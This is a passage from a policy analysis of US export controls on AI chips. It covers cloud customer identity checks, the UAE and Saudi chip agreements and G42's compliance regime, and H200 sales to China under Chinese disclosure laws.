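BIS asked for comments in 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21 responses. Many supported identity checks in principle, but most warned of the cost. Cloud companies did not collect a standard set of customer data and normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. In response, BIS let each company design its own procedures. It also offered companies with an approved programme against abuse of their services an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

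Some commenters thought that skilled attackers would evade the checks. The most skilled probably would have, and the Singapore example shows that a customer can conceal its parent company without lying. The records would still have been of some use in later investigations, because investigators could have started from a payment account and a list of internet addresses.

Commenters also feared that the power to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. BIS promised to consider the competitive harm before using that power and to give companies at least 180 days to comply. These promises were a reasonable response to the concern about bans, but they did not address customers who disliked having to disclose their owners' names.

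Some commenters who raised privacy objections wanted the US rule to be consistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and worried about its effect on the talks then under way on transatlantic data flows. Others wanted the rule to help US police obtain data on the owners of internet domains, which the GDPR had made harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it had tried to make the rule consistent with the GDPR, "either because the specific information requested is not protected" or because exemptions covered it.

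The GDPR protects individuals, so it mostly doesn't cover a company's name, parent or headquarters location. But a beneficial owner's name and home address are personal data, and internet addresses often are too. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American regulation does not qualify. The cloud company would have needed another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights.

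Sending the data to Washington could also conflict with the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless an international agreement supports it, although the transfer may have other legal grounds. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, holds that a company must find such grounds case by case, which is much more practical for an investigator's occasional request than for routine reports. A rule that asked for the corporate parent and its headquarters, and for fewer details about individuals, would have avoided much of this conflict and served export controls better.

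### The unfinished rule and the bills in Congress

The comment period ended in April 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, listed it as not yet enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, the basis for the training reports and resellers' duties. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order on hackers, so Commerce could in principle still finalize the identity checks.

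Data centres on US soil provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft estimate reported in Rogelberg (2026), *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does not cover these data centres. Most of that access is probably by one company, ByteDance, which the centre expected to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The centre's range of 10,000 to 200,000 suggests how little is public about even the largest tenants of American clouds. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify ByteDance and report any sufficiently large training run, but not other work. Rogelberg notes that some of the rented capacity may not serve Chinese AI laboratories at all.

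The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS require licences for remote access, overriding the agency's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. The bill would not itself specify what cloud companies must ask their customers. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval.

The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect a customer is a Chinese military user. Existing American law restricts what these companies may tell the government about their customers, so they may hesitate to report such suspicions (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Moolenaar said that the bill would "require" companies to verify users' identities, but the sponsors described voluntary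 reporting, which is much weaker because a company that does not check who its customers are will have few suspicions to report.

### Warning signs and Nvidia's terms

In May 2025, BIS published warning signs for chip sellers that also affect foreign cloud companies. Sellers now have reason to ask a cloud company whether its users are headquartered in China. This includes a Malaysian company that owns its own chips, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered.

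The answer, however, is an unverified affirmation. The Singapore tenant in the example is headquartered in Singapore, so the cloud company could truthfully affirm that the tenant is not headquartered in China. The warning sign about ultimate parents does not resolve this either, because the seller's customer is the cloud company, not the tenant. A cautious seller would also ask about the tenant's parent.

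Nvidia has more leverage than BIS over foreign cloud companies because it decides who gets scarce chips, and it reportedly began using that leverage in 2026. That August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relayed a report that Nvidia had told cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers Nvidia had approved.

In early November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The reported limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she was unaware of the report, but called for a "fair, transparent and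 non-discriminatory business environment".

Press accounts differ on what the percentage measures. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, while a later account describes it as a share of the chips rented out. The two measures could give quite different results if Chinese customers pay higher prices. A cloud company would also have to decide whether the Singapore tenant counts as Chinese, and an auditor would have little to check that decision against because the instruction was spoken.

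The terms tightened after the November rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes as part of a campaign against smuggling and diversion. Such monitoring may help show what has happened to the chips, but someone still has to identify the tenants.

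*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia now receives much the same information that BIS requested from data centres in October 2024. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists, since they would show which neoclouds have real demand and who their best customers are. It has not publicly committed to passing the names to BIS, which would have to request or demand them.

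## The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Before July 2026, American companies exported AI chips to the Gulf under individual licences, on terms that the US government negotiated with governments and companies there. Morgan Lewis observes that the Trump administration has in practice applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks and security conditions through such case-by-case deals. Unlike the rule, which was public, most of the terms that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia agreed to are secret.

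### The first bargain, over Chinese equipment

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Under American pressure, G42 gave up its shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, and the Huawei equipment in its data centres.

Much of what outsiders know about G42's removal of Chinese hardware comes from *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the country in late 2024. A G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had watched the Huawei machines being removed.

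Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which the companies developed in consultation with both governments. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 also may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. Microsoft thus took on part of a regulator's job. In late 2024 the US government reportedly licensed the export of H100s to a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE.

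### The campus agreement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies, starting with 1 gigawatt. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the first gigawatt would power about 350,000 chips, and the whole campus about 1.75 million.

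The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) promised that the two countries would improve know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The campus's computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, "and approved cloud service providers". This limits who can be a direct tenant, but the department did not say which customers the tenants would have to refuse, or who would approve the other cloud providers.

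In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres on a matching basis. It also reaffirmed a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the US government agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the official summary of the deal, is four short paragraphs long. It provided for a working group within 30 days to implement the agreement and monitor progress. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months later.

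### The licences of November 2025

Few chips shipped at first. Just Security attributes the delay to disputes within the US government, and reports that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had obtained the Trump administration's first licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE, which nearly tripled the company's computing power there.

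On 19 November the department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s per company, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unapproved buyers in either country through 2027. The companies had wanted much more, with G42 seeking 100,000 chips a year and Humain advertising 600,000 over three years.

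Both licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave no details, but said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some terms were still open when the department announced the approvals.

The department has not published the licences, and US law generally keeps such documents confidential. The best public evidence of G42's duties comes from company documents that CSIS saw in late 2024, which describe the requirements of earlier licences. The later licences may be stricter. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says that BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

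| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the computing power | On the Abu Dhabi campus, American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies | Who approves the cloud companies, and which customers they must refuse |
| Customer screening | G42 makes closer checks on customers that train the most advanced models (CSIS) | How far G42 traces a customer's owners, and what proof it accepts |
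| Reporting | G42 had to keep records and notify BIS of violations (CSIS) | How often the companies report under the 2025 licences, and whether they name customers |
| Inspection | G42 had to accept "conformity inspections" (CSIS) | Who carries them out, how often, and whether inspectors may read customer files |
| Chinese equipment and partners | G42 removed Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese shares | What the licences forbid, and whether they restrict related Emirati companies |

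Much less is public about Humain. In October 2026 it added 84 megawatts of computing capacity to its deal with Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. BIS may well know who the customer is. By Just Security's ratio, 50 megawatts could power about 17,500 GB300s, half the number the November licence allowed.

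### G42's compliance system

G42 runs its American chips under what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and technical controls for its data centres developed under the guidance of both governments. Under these rules, G42 screens staff, restricts who can enter the buildings or log in to the machines, records activity and keeps regulated computing separate from the rest. The controls draw on a US government catalogue of security measures, and CSIS reports that G42 voluntarily adopted more than 100 measures from it. G42 says the system is approved under BIS guidelines.

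Microsoft similarly says it received licences for its own Emirati data centres from the Biden administration largely because of the "substantial work" it did to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. CSIS cites press reports that US Defense Department contractors audit the G42 data centres that Microsoft operates.

The CSIS researchers toured one data centre and found nothing to contradict the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial practice. They also noted that many of the measures on G42's list are standard in the industry. They did not have the technical details needed to judge whether such measures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

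In early 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious addition, the "Common Operating Picture". This is a continuous record of where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are running. The company also wants to use cryptography to track each "token", a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes. Such a record could be far more informative than the half-yearly customer list that BIS designed in 2024. It might show, for instance, that a customer who signed up to run a small chatbot was using thousands of chips day and night.

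But the record could link this activity only to an account, so the Singapore tenant would appear under its real name and its parent in Shenzhen would remain hidden.

Accounts also differ on how far the work has progressed. G42 announced an "intent to develop" the system. In March 2026 the US State Department described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" it, in a statement reproduced in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. The Emirati embassy writes that G42 is already piloting the system and that it gives "US partners" a real-time view. It is unclear whether those partners include BIS or only companies such as Microsoft. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has welcomed the system as "a voluntary framework". If it is voluntary, G42 could presumably switch it off without breaking a licence.

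### Deliveries and the exemption of July 2026

Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had reached the UAE, without giving a number. By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, whose drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Construction in Abu Dhabi continued, and in October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the start date for the first 200 megawatts, although the embassy's figure is 500 megawatts.

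On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring a licence for AI chips going to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, or to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless BIS agrees to add them to the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also heads. The rule made no comparable change for Saudi Arabia.

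The exemption applies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A customer that rents computing power over a network receives no item, so G42 would normally be the end user of its servers, and its customers would not have to be on the list.

The exemption does not require companies to report their customers to BIS. BIS also left the address column blank in the table of approved Emirati companies, whereas the 2024 approval programme required the address of every site. Just Security points out that BIS had used licences to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that those limits no longer apply once the licences are gone. The limits may also end for earlier deliveries, because under the EAR a licence's conditions generally stop binding a company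 once the same goods no longer need a licence.

The exemption does not override the EAR's restrictions on particular end uses and end users, such as military intelligence. The Just Security article also predates the general rule on remote access that BIS issued in November.

G42 and Core42 have the exemption only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must become US companies or apply again. Just Security mentions reports of an Emirati promise to turn G42 into a US company with mainly American owners. This change would make it much easier for US investigators to demand G42's records, though the rule does not define what counts as a US company.

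### What the Gulf states gained and gave up

The UAE got the chips and, in July 2026, a place in the same export control group as America's close allies. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that the July rule also reduces the cases in which Emirati investors must notify the US committee that screens foreign investment. So the UAE won some relief from disclosure for its investors while G42 was offering Washington a closer look at its data centres.

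The concessions included giving up much of G42's business with China, reserving a large share of the Abu Dhabi campus for American operators, and making very large investments in the United States. A G42 executive also complained to CSIS that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing business to competitors with looser rules. The executive wanted Washington to standardise the requirements and apply them worldwide, which the withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 would have partly done.

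Emirati officials seldom object to the controls in principle, but they have complained about how the United States treats their country. One told CSIS that the United States could not be expected to "shoot itself in the foot", and a G42 executive called the company "just collateral damage" in America's competition with China. Another official resented that the UAE was "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in an export control group that included countries such as Yemen and Pakistan. Another complained that the requirements kept changing, saying "as a partner we need stability". The July rule largely addressed the complaint about the UAE's export control group.

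Emirati officials publicly present the concessions as the UAE's own decision. "We made a choice", Al Otaiba said. According to the State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting, Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". The embassy also cites a precedent for letting foreign officials work on Emirati soil. US border officers at Abu Dhabi's airport already enforce American law and inspect passengers before they board.

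G42 uses the word "sovereign" in another sense when it sells to governments. In The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation*, a Core42 executive said the compliance system also works as a "sovereign wrapper" around public cloud services such as Microsoft's, keeping a government's data in its own country. In January 2026 G42 began offering foreign governments "digital embassies", which are supposed to keep them in control of their data and computing wherever the machines are.

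The two promises can conflict. A ministry's files could stay in Abu Dhabi, encrypted and under Emirati law, while a log shared with Americans recorded when and how heavily the ministry used the chips. Some government customers would consider even that usage record sensitive. When G42 announced the tracking system, it did not explain what the Americans could see about such customers.

Saudi Arabia has so far had a weaker deal than the UAE. The licences of November 2025 gave Humain the same number of chips as its Emirati counterpart, but it still needs a licence for more. Both countries also depend heavily on Nvidia. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes their plans as a huge bet on the company and warns that turmoil there could complicate them.

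### Chinese ties, secrecy and trust

Critics doubt that the UAE has separated itself from China as thoroughly as G42's scrapped servers suggest. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS considers this closer to a reorganisation than a divestment. It also points to e&, a state-owned telecommunications company that works with Huawei and, as of 2021, owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the developer of Microsoft's Emirati data centres. A condition that binds only G42 would not cover e&.

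The UAE's defenders can reply that nobody asked it to stop trading with China, and that the United States hasn't stopped either. CSIS accepts this and asks instead whether the UAE can keep its most sensitive technology separate from that trade. That seems the fairer test, but it is also the one the public has the least evidence to judge.

The secrecy of the terms is also a political problem, because officials cannot easily show that they asked as much of the UAE as they would have asked of anyone else. Just Security notes that the November 2025 licences came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX, which later featured in the July rule, had used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)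 reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testify about the rule and its risks to national security. The timing does not prove that the money influenced the decisions.

The case for the agreements rests partly on the concern that the UAE might otherwise turn to China for technology. An Emirati official told CSIS that China was pressing the UAE hard to turn away from the United States in strategic technology. A senior Microsoft representative added that Huawei was using the slow American approvals to win Emirati officials back. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chip company Cerebras, which supplies G42, welcomed the July rule because it would keep supporters of American values "within our technology ecosystem", according to The Edge Singapore. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues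 that the Gulf partnerships could become models for others if they build in transparency, accountability and security.

This is a good argument for selling chips to the Gulf, and it was a good argument for the licences, which let BIS set conditions and withhold the next shipment if a company broke them. It is a weaker argument for lifting the licence requirement. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July rule, and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

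The United States can still revoke the exemption, and G42 will keep needing new chips, so the company has a strong reason to comply. But officials would first have to discover a violation, and they would rely largely on G42's own records of its customers.

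## Chip sales to China: customer screening and Chinese law on disclosure

G42 could invite American auditors into its data centres because its government wanted the deal. Chinese companies have less freedom because Chinese law restricts what they may tell foreign authorities. In January 2026 the United States nevertheless began considering sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided the exporter told BIS who would use them. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

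### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it refused almost all of them. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. The TPP of AMD's competing MI325X is about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the limit just above it.

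The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to America, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The presumption of denial still applies to shipments straight from Taiwan to Shanghai and to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, although American officials would probably find it easier to visit the one in Malaysia.

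An exporter that wants case-by-case review must supply nine certifications. The exporter signs them all, but it knows only some of the facts itself.

| What the exporter must supply | Who knows the facts |
|---|---|
| The chip's performance, and the number already shipped to US customers | Exporter |
| Evidence that the sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Exporter, and its manufacturer in part |
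| Evidence that exports to China and Macau will stay within 50 per cent of US shipments | Exporter |
| Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no prohibited party will get remote access | Buyer |
| A description of the buyer's KYC procedures against such access | Buyer |
| A list of certain remote users | Buyer, and any cloud company that rents out the chips |
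| Verification of limits on what cloud companies do with models trained on the chips | Buyer and cloud company |
| A description of physical security at the buyer's site | Buyer |
| Confirmation that an independent laboratory will test every shipment | Exporter and laboratory |

BIS can check the figures on American sales against invoices and customs records. The 50 per cent cap applies to all shipments of the product since its launch, so if American customers had received two million H200s, Nvidia could send one million to China. The cap is expressed in products in the rule's introduction and in TPP in the regulation, but for a single model the two give the same limit. Once American buyers move on to newer chips, the number of older chips allowed under the cap hardly grows.

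The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no stake in the sale. It may test a sample it picks from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared. This is useful if the exporter has changed the design, but the laboratory learns nothing about the customer.

### What the exporter says about remote users

The list of remote users gives BIS more information about users than any of its earlier public schemes did. The exporter must name the intended cloud customers who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The Singapore tenant with a parent in Shenzhen would belong on this list, whereas the half-yearly reports of 2024 did not ensure that it would be named. The exporter must get the names from the buyer or from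 another party to the sale that knows them.

The list shows the users intended at the time of the application. The published conditions don't require the exporter to update it when the buyer signs new customers, although BIS could add such a duty to an individual licence. An exporter may also apply without the certifications and promise to supply them before shipment, so BIS can begin its review before it receives any users' names.

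Almost every customer of a large Chinese cloud company is in one of the eight countries. A full customer list could reveal much of the company's AI business to Nvidia and, through Nvidia, to a foreign government. The company has an incentive to name a few well-known customers and describe the rest as internal use, which Nvidia would struggle to disprove.

The conditions also bar a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to any end user not listed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Nor may the buyer give a prohibited party access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from doing so with a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

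BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. Its options are limited in China, where American officials need the Chinese Commerce Ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer. BIS expected the rule to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to complete the form but not to question a Chinese cloud company about its customers.

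### Licences in Washington, limits in Beijing

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each could buy up to about 100,000 chips. Together, they could have bought about a million.

The Chinese government limited H200 sales more than the US rule did. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that the H200 was not permitted. Six months after the US rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His count included both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*,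 2026).

By then Beijing had begun to relent, and officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, that they could buy some H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) adds that buyers had to request approval, stating how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Chinese buyers thus had to justify the same purchase to two governments. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency in chips.

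ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing issued its own import licences case by case and required companies to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

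In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already reached their licensed destination. But the exporter had to describe security at the buyer's own premises, which might not have included a warehouse. So many idle chips in a major trading port are an obvious target for smugglers, even though sending them to another country would require a new US licence.

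On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. That is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Kessler's testimony makes large sales before July unlikely. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales as revenue, or the estimate of the stockpile was too high.

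### An approved buyer with an empty office

One of the companies Washington approved was New Matrix, which was to assemble H200s into servers. In November 2026 *New York Times* reporters visited its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been. New Matrix was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the investigation.

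New Matrix was about 17 months old. Chinese business records linked its owners to a private equity fund, named in later reports as Wise Road, which the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts inferred that New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but a young company may have good reasons for working somewhere other than its registered office. 彭 notes that the newspaper had also written about another approved company, Maginfra, in September. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved companies with ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

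The link to the fund may not have barred the sale. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a truce with China. When US officials approved New Matrix, they could therefore treat a listed owner as a warning sign and weigh it against other facts. An address is much easier to check than a list of remote users, and someone in Beijing could easily have visited this one.

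Time pressure may have been part of the problem. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). These accounts don't mention New Matrix, so they cannot explain that approval, but they suggest that the case-by-case review was less thorough than the nine certifications make it appear.

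New Matrix assembles servers, and a company in that business normally sells the servers it builds. Even a flawless check of New Matrix would therefore have left BIS relying on what the company said about its customers, and on what those customers said about theirs.

### What Chinese law lets a buyer disclose

Several Chinese laws bear on the answers that Nvidia has to collect.

The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose its business licence. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, contains the same ban for data about individuals. BIS both issues licences and investigates crimes, so it is debatable whether a customer list in a licence application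 goes to a "law enforcement body". The buyer gives the list to Nvidia, a private company, but knows that Nvidia will pass it to BIS, so a cautious Chinese lawyer would probably ask for approval first.

China's 2020 Export Control Law is less well known but applies more directly. It requires anyone in China who sends information related to export controls abroad to do so lawfully, and forbids sending such information if it could endanger national security. The law does not define that danger, so the ban could plausibly cover a list of the companies that train China's best AI models.

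Other Chinese laws restrict compliance with foreign rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out, or help carry out, another state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed by a breach can sue in a Chinese court. If Alibaba bought H200s and refused to rent them to a Chinese company on the Entity List, as the January rule requires, the company could argue that Alibaba was helping to enforce an American sanction. Alibaba would have to answer that it was only following its contract with its supplier.

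The government reads this law broadly. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide about using Huawei's AI chips, the Commerce Ministry said that anyone who enforced the American measures or helped enforce them might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Under rules from January 2021, the ministry can also order companies in China not to comply with a foreign law that it considers unjustified. Companies can apply for an exemption, and the state may support those that suffer serious losses by obeying the order.

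China's revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, also puts pressure on foreign suppliers. The government can restrict trade with a foreign company if that company harms China's interests by breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies or discriminating against them. Nvidia could face such restrictions if it cut off a Chinese customer that refused to name its users, although the government would then be punishing a supplier that Chinese companies still want to buy from.

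A Chinese buyer may be unable to comply with both governments' rules as written. But most of the Chinese laws allow disclosure with official permission, and Beijing already decides which companies may import H200s. It can allow the disclosures for purchases it favours and invoke the law against the others. The uncertainty helps the Chinese government more than the buyer, which cannot know in advance how much it may safely tell Nvidia. BIS cannot tell whether a list of users is short because the buyer has few customers or because an official removed some names.

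### The dispute over tracking in Nvidia's chips

If a buyer won't cooperate, chips could be designed to report their own location. In 2025, some members of Congress proposed requiring this capability in exported AI chips. The Chinese government objected before Congress had passed any such requirement.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for chip tracking and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It ordered the company to supply documents and explain the risk of "backdoors", which are hidden ways into a device that bypass its owner's controls.

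Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. He argued that hackers would eventually gain access to any secret control built into the hardware. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American scheme of the 1990s that would have given the government access to encrypted calls. Researchers found serious flaws in that scheme. Reber wrote that a phone owner who turns on a "find my phone" service is in a different position because the owner controls the software.

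This responded to Washington as much as to Beijing. It is persuasive on kill switches, because whoever controlled them could turn off a hospital's computers. It is weaker on location, because a chip can reply to a timed signal without giving anyone power over it. Nvidia later developed optional software that could estimate the location of customers' chips, and its Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds went further.

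The Chinese regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But its worry about future backdoors was reasonable, since the proposals in Congress were public and Nvidia would have had to comply if they passed. The January 2026 rule contains no location check, but it requires every chip to pass through the United States for testing, which gives a suspicious customer another reason to wonder whether the chips were tampered with on the way.

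### China's own questions about end users

China also asks foreign buyers to say who will use its exports. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, missiles and electronics. China does most of the mining and over nine-tenths of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

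The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but the foreign buyer has to state who will use the goods and for what. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that some officials had also asked European companies for details of their production and the names of their customers. An Italian loudspeaker maker had to send photographs and videos of its production line. Indian makers of car parts needed their own government and the Chinese embassy in Delhi to endorse their certificates. Similarly, American approval of a foreign data centre in 2024 depended partly on assurances from the host country's government.

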